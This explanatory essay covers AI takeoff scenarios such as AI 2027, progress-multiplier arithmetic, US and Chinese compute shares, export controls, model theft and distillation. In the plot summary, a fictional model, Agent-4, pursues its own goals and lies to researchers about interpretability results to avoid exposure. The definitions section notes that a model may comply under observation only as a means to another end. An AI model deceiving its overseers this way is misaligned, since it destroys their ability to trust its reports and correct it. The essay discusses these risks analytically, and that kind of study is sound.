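# How AI takeoff scenarios model a US government that deploys advanced AI to outpace China

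## The scenarios and the terms they use

A takeoff scenario is a story, with dates, about how AI progress speeds up once AI does AI research, and what people and states do meanwhile. Several have appeared since 2024. In most of them, an American company builds AI that accelerates its own development, the US government ties itself to that company, and both hurry because they fear that China will build such AI first. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to a 2026 post, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

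### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. People use both terms loosely, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, uses a demanding definition. Its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

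An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. A company uses its AI for research, which produces a better AI sooner than people alone would, and that AI speeds up the next round of research. Forecasters express this speedup as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone.

*AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute, which is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The fictional company at the centre of *AI 2027* builds datacentres that can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many.

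Training an AI produces a file of numbers called the model weights. In *AI 2027*, this file is several terabytes for the most advanced models. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the AI without repeating the training, so the weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

Misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. This can happen because developers do not write goals directly into a model. Instead, they write a document describing how the model should behave, train it to comply, and observe what it does. A model that behaves well under observation may have absorbed the document, but *AI 2027* gives other possible explanations in its footnotes. The model may be complying for now as a means to some other end, or it may have learned the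 rules only for situations like those in training.

### Six scenarios and their purposes

Some of these works are forecasts, which events can prove wrong. Others are policy arguments or plans, and what happens by a given date is much weaker evidence of whether they were right.

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is now mainly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for later scenarios. Leopold Aschenbrenner published it soon after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking. He had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security. The essay is both a forecast and a call to arms, with the Chinese Communist Party as the adversary. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and extrapolates the trend to superintelligence before the end of the decade. In the retelling in *America's Superintelligence Project*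 (Harris and Harris, 2025), alarming demonstrations or accidents then alert the national security agencies, and the president receives proposals ranging from locking down the laboratories to nationalising the research.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, published a report in April 2025 that is closer to a feasibility study than a story. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", and the two spent twelve months working out how the government could set up such a project and how it might fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They think a national project would need a new, secure datacentre and close ties to counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival projects abroad. They portray China mainly as a thief and saboteur. They believe its agents have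 almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and write that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Many of their sources are anonymous and some passages are redacted, so outsiders can check only part of the report. They also concede that superintelligence may turn out to be uncontrollable, whoever builds it.

*AI 2027*, published the same month, is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. In its story, the US government begins as a customer of the leading AI company and ends up sharing in the company's decisions. China merges its own AI companies and steals from the leading American company.

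*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios, each with two endings, against which policymakers can test a policy. The scenarios are built on two questions: whether automated research drives rapid growth in ability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or many compete. CFG drew on structured feedback from outside experts and on informal contact with other scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team. The set is useful here because some of its scenarios depart from the picture of a race between two states. In "Plateau", talk of an arms race has largely faded by early 2027 because officials no longer believe that AI will give either side a decisive military edge. In "Big AI", China lags because it lacks hardware, and the worry shifts to a handful of firms that, in one ending, even governments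 cannot challenge. A race between two states therefore depends on AI continuing to improve fast and on both governments believing that it will.

Only one of the six, Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), comes from an AI developer. It compares two futures, one in which Washington has tightened its limits on China's access to American chips and models, and one in which it has not. The paper is openly advocacy. It gives the government the job of regulating trade and speeding up the use of AI at home and among allies, and does not discuss taking over a company. It treats the Chinese Communist Party as the rival to keep well behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access it wants to restrict, so its claims about how well restrictions work need checking against other evidence.

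The latest scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and launched in July 2026, which describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project said at the launch that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the governments' intervention. The project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it intends the later events in the story as predictions of what would follow if they did. It chose a story over a policy paper because it thinks most AI proposals break down when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of their success.

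### The plot of *AI 2027*

The leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research, and by early 2026 it is speeding up the company's work. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership, short of chips and falling behind, starts merging the country's AI research into one collective around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. By March thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped produce Agent-3, which codes better and much faster than any human. Its successor, Agent-4, overtakes OpenBrain's human researchers and is more seriously misaligned. Earlier models sometimes lied to look good, but Agent-4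 pursues its own aims and intends to align the next system to itself. Researchers then find that it has been lying to them about the results of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, apparently because the finished work could expose it. The story leaks and the public is furious. OpenBrain's leaders and senior officials have to choose between pressing on and going back to a less capable model. The evidence against Agent-4 is frightening but speculative, DeepCent is only a few months behind, and they stand to lose a great deal of power by slowing down. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

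### How the authors wrote it, and what they disclaim

Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario published in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT it anticipated models that reason in written steps, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the scenario was published, they split publicly in mid-2024, and he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

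The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. This testing makes the plot more likely to be coherent, but it is weaker evidence that the plot is probable, because players and reviewers start from the premises they are given.

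The team wrote the race ending first and, by its own account, was not aiming for any particular outcome. It then wrote the slowdown ending to reach a hopeful result from roughly the same starting point, and says in footnotes that this was harder. The slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence of what the team expects.

AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures, and its writers hope it does not come to pass. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI's own contribution to research begins to change those trends, and the writers acknowledge that events could run up to about five times slower or faster than in the text.

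A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 addresses a misunderstanding about its title. At publication, its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians were later than the mode because such estimates have a long tail. AGI might be two years off or thirty, and the chance of a long wait makes the median later without changing the most likely year.

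### How the dates have moved

The authors' forecast dates moved later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. Around the turn of the year they released a more elaborate model, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was then late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. By April 2026 that median had moved to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

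Shifts of this size are easy to produce with such a model. It has 33 parameters, and one of them sets whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. Changing that one alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper's alternative model has eight parameters and produced the date in the title.

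In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70 to 90%.

That August update also introduced a method that relies less on the contested parameter. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the current factor was 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that a factor of 20 marks an automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and ends in the spring of 2028. The update clarified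 that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't cover a scenario in which a government slows it down.

Their newest forecast, of 10 November 2026, is much more aggressive. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress very roughly twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most bullish author's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that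 AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives February 2027.

Lifland and colleagues wrote the post in a hurry and warn that it may contain modelling errors. Its heavy reliance on a single report about one company is a more serious problem. Karthik Tadepalli had published an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but later questioned the conclusions others drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superiority in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which faster AI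 research does not supply. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The first objection seems right. Evidence now supports the early chapters of *AI 2027*, but the step to superintelligence still depends on the model's assumptions.

Forecasters who accept much of the same evidence still make different predictions. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in late November. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts that chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought a 20% chance was enough to require a plan.

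## How faster AI research turns a small lead into a large one

In the takeoff scenarios, the company with the better AI gets more research done each month, so a lead of a few months grows. *AI 2027* quantifies this speedup with the progress multiplier, and much of its plot depends on the multiplier's values.

### What the progress multiplier measures

With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers all the time research takes, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code ten times faster than a person gives a multiplier well below 10.

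Faster AI research improves algorithms more quickly, but compute keeps growing at its usual pace because a better training method does not get a datacentre built sooner. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

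Suppose that compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year. An ordinary year then brings two triplings of effective compute, one from each source. With a multiplier of 10, algorithms triple ten times in the year and compute still triples once. That makes eleven triplings instead of two, so total progress is 5.5 times as fast as usual. *AI 2027* rounds this to about 5. For any multiplier *m*, as long as algorithms supply half of ordinary progress:

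total speed-up = (*m* + 1) / 2

The result depends on the assumption that algorithms supply half of ordinary progress. If they supplied only a third, making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast would make total progress 4 times as fast.

Ten triplings in a year would make algorithms about 59,000 times more efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. The multiplier is a relative speed, so it doesn't measure how much improvement remains. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a GPT-4-class model had been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. Human researchers would have reached the same limits after five to ten years.

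### How the multiplier grows in *AI 2027*

| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top humans at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies organised like a company, with divisions and managers | 10 |
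| August 2027 | AI better than humans at all parts of AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, each copy better at AI research than any human | 50 |

An AI vastly better than the best human researchers follows in November 2027, and superintelligence in December.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* dates these steps by estimating how long each would take if humans did all the work, then dividing by the speed-up expected from AI. A step that needs five years of human research takes six months at an average speed-up of 10 times. The estimates assume no increase in training compute. They start from a superhuman coder in March 2027, so they cover only the pace of progress after that point.

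In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which *AI 2027* equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. Coding is only one part of research, and once code is plentiful, progress depends on having enough chips to run experiments and on choosing good ones, a skill the scenario calls "research taste". Agent-2 had about as much research taste as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. The skill is hard to train because the results of a choice take so long to come in.

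By June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. Research would still slow by half if the remaining human researchers left. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of thinking in a week. OpenBrain as a whole also makes about a year of algorithmic progress in a week. Having 300,000 researchers instead of a few thousand adds very little because they are all waiting for the same chips to run experiments. The rise in research speedup from 4 times to 50 times in six months therefore depends on the assumption that better judgement about experiments can make up for a shortage of compute to run them.

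The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it uses lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

### A worked example

In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, DeepCent's is 10, and China is two calendar months behind. If this means that DeepCent needs two months at its present speed to reach OpenBrain's current level, the gap is 2 × 10 = 20 months of research by humans alone.

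In each further calendar month OpenBrain does 25 ordinary months of research and DeepCent does 10. The gap grows by 15:

gap after *t* calendar months = 20 + (25 − 10) × *t*

If OpenBrain does research at 25 times the ordinary pace and DeepCent at 10 times, a lead equal to 20 months of ordinary research grows to 50 in two calendar months. DeepCent would need five calendar months to do that much research. If OpenBrain instead stopped completely when its lead was 20 months, DeepCent would catch up in two calendar months. OpenBrain could slow from 25 to 10 times the ordinary pace without losing any of that lead, and if it slowed to 5 times, DeepCent would take four calendar months to catch up.

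Because of this arithmetic, OpenBrain's leaders face a dilemma when they discover that Agent-4 has deceived them. Human researchers would have needed almost two years to build the company's lead, but it gives the leaders only two months to investigate.

The example's simplest assumption is that both multipliers stay fixed, but in the story both are rising. "Two months behind" could also mean that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June. OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 since then. If it rose smoothly, OpenBrain has done about 33 ordinary months of research in those two months, and DeepCent would need more than three months to catch up at its current speed.

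If DeepCent followed exactly the same path as OpenBrain two months later, it would stay two months behind on the calendar. The gap measured in months of research at the ordinary pace would still grow, from about 33 in August to more than 80 in October, because OpenBrain's research keeps speeding up. A lead in calendar months widens only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage. *AI 2027* projects that DeepCent will be slower, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%.

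The calculation also covers only algorithmic progress. If compute grows at its ordinary pace on both sides, the formula above gives total speeds of 13 and 5.5. The gap then starts at 11 months of ordinary progress and widens by 7.5 months each month, half as fast as before. The calculation assumes DeepCent does all its own research, without stolen weights, leaked methods or copied models.

Diminishing returns could shrink the lead instead. The leader reaches hard problems first, and if its progress stalls there, the follower catches up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain nearly exhausts what Agent-4's design can offer but finds a successor before its progress stalls. Whether a small lead becomes a large one therefore depends on how many improvements remain for the leader to find and how quickly AI can find them.

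### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which gave outside evaluators access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary of the findings, Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

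The public evidence for the estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

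This figure measures total progress, so it can't be compared directly with the multipliers in the table. A doubling of total progress would imply a multiplier of 3 if compute had grown at its usual rate and AI had caused the whole acceleration. The multiplier is probably lower, because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check the case for a doubling far better than the case that it will continue.

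In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Measures of activity tend to show larger gains than measures of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, and every model gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. The gain is far below eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and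 the conclusion. Even a correct figure for researchers' output would not be a progress multiplier, because a laboratory whose staff produce twice as much does not have twice as many chips for experiments.

AI has quickly become better at research tasks. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. *AI 2027* started from a doubling time of four months and expected it to shorten, so on this measure AI progress is keeping up with the scenario.

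Unlike much research, these tasks have answers that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good. *AI 2027* predicted this weakness but had OpenBrain overcome it within months by training Agent-3 on open-ended research challenges.

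*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that came closer to real AI research. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, but a multiplier of 10 or more requires finding new methods.

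In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after the equivalent milestone in *AI 2027*. The company cautioned in the report that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

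OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that its agents' abilities are uneven. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing the code that serves models to users. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents that complete almost half of their tasks save a lot of labour, but someone still has to check which tasks they completed.

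Google DeepMind's evidence is the hardest to fit into this picture. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up of its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment in its organisation. In late November its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Stephen Morris's interview with him for the Financial Times also appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), meaning "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves".

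Both statements may be true if the speed-up arrived in the weeks between them or was too small to show up in the index. But only the October report rests on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that wants to be seen in the lead. AI now seems to speed up progress substantially at one leading company, though the exact amount is uncertain, and its effect at the others is less clear.

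At speeds like these, AI research does little to widen a lead. If the leader has a multiplier of 2, and a rival with a multiplier of 1.5 needs six months to reach the leader's present position, the gap is 9 ordinary months. It grows by half an ordinary month per calendar month, so it doubles in a year and a half, compared with about six weeks in the August 2027 example. The claim that a small lead quickly becomes large depends on the multipliers in the lower half of the table, and no company has reported multipliers close to those.

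### From better AI to military power

Governments value a lead in AI research because they expect to turn it into power. *Situational Awareness* argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials are asking by August 2027 whether a lead of only six months would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" through cyberattacks, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Chinese leaders fear that the United States could do this to them. At a multiplier of 25, six months contain more than twelve years of ordinary algorithmic research, which helps explain the comparison with Iraq's outdated army.

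But those twelve years of AI research don't include building or testing weapons, or training soldiers to use them. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, even after it works, because they have to buy it, test it, connect it to older systems and change how units fight. *AI 2027* includes some of this delay. In the scenario, the Pentagon is hiring OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but procurement rules and bureaucracy slow the work. Nine months later, the president is still asking whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks.

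A lead survives this kind of delay if both sides are delayed equally. Suppose the leader gets a decisive AI two months before its rival, and each needs 24 months to put it to military use. The leader still has two months in which only its forces are ready, although the rival has had two years to anticipate this and prepare. If the rival needs only 22 months, the advantage is gone. Small leads in AI are therefore fragile, because armed forces very often differ by a few months in how fast they adopt a technology.

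People who expect a decisive advantage reply that superintelligence would shorten the delay. It could design weapons, plan their production, find faults in simulation and write the software that connects them to existing systems. Most of the delay does not apply to cyberattacks anyway. *AI 2027*'s Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. An intelligence agency can use them without building a factory or retraining an army.

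The reply is convincing for software and less so for everything else. Factories need materials and construction time, and new weapons need real-world trials. Robots directed by superintelligence might speed up both, but ordinary industry has to build the first of those robots. Getting permission also takes time. A government can shorten the wait by letting AI make decisions that officials used to check, but this creates its own risk. Even cyberattacks have limits in the story, where the American attack on DeepCent fails because China has disconnected its main datacentre from outside networks.

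Nuclear weapons are harder to overcome, because an attacker has to disable almost all of its opponent's warheads, including those on submarines, or the means to launch them. It has to succeed on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the opponent. A superintelligence might find a way, and evidence from today's systems cannot rule that out. But the attacker's leaders would have to risk their cities on an AI's assurance that the plan will work. A lead of several years would give them time to test parts of the plan and build defences against any surviving warheads, which a two-month lead would not allow even if it contained years' worth of AI research.

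## How chips, theft and copying decide the size of the lead

In the scenarios, the size and duration of the US lead over China depend on how many chips each country has, whether China steals the leading American model, and how much Chinese developers can copy from models that are on sale or free to download.

### Chips and export controls

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. This comes from smuggled banned chips, older chips it bought, and domestic chips about three years behind the best from Taiwan. By August 2027, China's share is 10% and American companies' combined share is 70%. Rival companies divide the American total, while almost all of China's compute goes to its leading developer, DeepCent. OpenBrain, the leading American developer, has 20% of the world's compute, only about twice as much as DeepCent.

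Better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips, but Anthropic argues that they cannot do so for long, because researchers discover them by running experiments, which need compute. An advantage in chips therefore becomes an advantage in algorithms, especially once AI does the research, because the AI also needs chips to run.

The US government uses export controls to keep the shares unequal. American companies design the most capable AI chips and Taiwanese factories make them, so the US government can require a licence for each sale. It also restricts exports of chipmaking machines, which limits how fast China can make its own advanced chips.

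The actual shares of compute are close to those in the story. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch AI's figures, reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

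Epoch relied mainly on customs records, because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. These records show where chips were sent, but they miss smuggled chips, and a Chinese company may be using chips in Malaysia over the internet. The share that China can use is therefore probably somewhat above 10%.

Bogaart and colleagues also report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals about 25 months of growth, but recent estimates put Chinese models only two to nine months behind. The lag is shorter partly because American companies split their chips among several competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. Talent, efficient engineering or copying must account for the rest of the difference.

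Export controls are only one reason for the difference in compute. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan names scarce capital as another. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Chinese developers would probably have fewer chips than American ones even if they could buy them freely. The American share of compute also depends on building datacentres at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction.

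### How the rules changed, and how companies got around them

From October 2022, anyone shipping cutting-edge chips to China needed a licence, which officials were to refuse by default. President Trump ended that policy in December 2025 and let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 processors to approved Chinese buyers (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*). The Commerce Department now reviews such sales case by case, and the government negotiated a 25% share of the revenue.

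Chinese companies have also obtained chips without a licence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Separately, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. An opinion article by Pensalwar puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion, well above what either the trade data or the prosecution would support on its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

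Even $10 billion is small beside the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on datacentres this year, but it is more than half of what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in a year. Smuggling on this scale could greatly help one or two Chinese laboratories while barely changing the national shares.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and it was legal. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model in a Southeast Asian datacentre full of chips that it could not import. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way, according to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

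The administration then acted on its own when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule on 15 November to stop companies from using foreign datacentres to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), datacentres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November.

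Within a year, Washington made it easier for China to buy advanced chips and harder to rent them. *AI 2027* predicted that controls would tighten as AI became more important, but not that a president would approve sales in return for a share of the revenue.

### What a stolen model is worth

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been stealing algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain for years, but model weights are much harder to steal. Chinese leaders expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. In mid-2026 they could try to steal Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. If they wait, they may get a better model or find that they can no longer steal one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

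The theft gives China the same model as OpenBrain for a few weeks but doesn't reduce the American lead in chips. DeepCent needs time to get the model running efficiently, and OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March. By August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but its research still moves at about half of OpenBrain's pace. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. The secrets it already has are of little use to it because it has no notable AI project.

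Leaks of algorithmic secrets are a longer-lasting problem for OpenBrain. A person can remember many of these secrets and pass them on in conversation, and one spy keeps doing so for months after officials are satisfied that the weights are safe. China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before investigators catch the spy in August. From then on, China has to train its own models.

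The theft also convinces American officials that they are in an arms race, and leads both countries to move forces around Taiwan. These effects persist after Agent-2 is obsolete and make both governments less willing to slow down.

There is much less public evidence of real weight theft than of chip smuggling. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up by illicitly obtaining chips and by illicitly using American models through their normal interfaces. It does not list stolen weights, although a stolen model would have strengthened its case. A company might not disclose a theft, though, or might not know about it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris report evidence of infiltration, but it comes mostly from anonymous sources and cannot settle whether weights have been stolen.

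### Distillation and open weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier gives the stronger model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can do this as a customer, without access to the stronger model's weights. Much of the money spent on building the stronger model went into research and failed experiments, and the copier avoids most of that expense.

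American companies restrict access to their models from China, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the restrictions. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spares laboratories the expense of creating their own data, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door". OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. But Anthropic's paper does not estimate how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying.

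Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, denies that it reached the frontier by copying. It says the gains of its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). This claim addresses only part of the accusation, since a company can design its own architecture and still train it on another model's answers.

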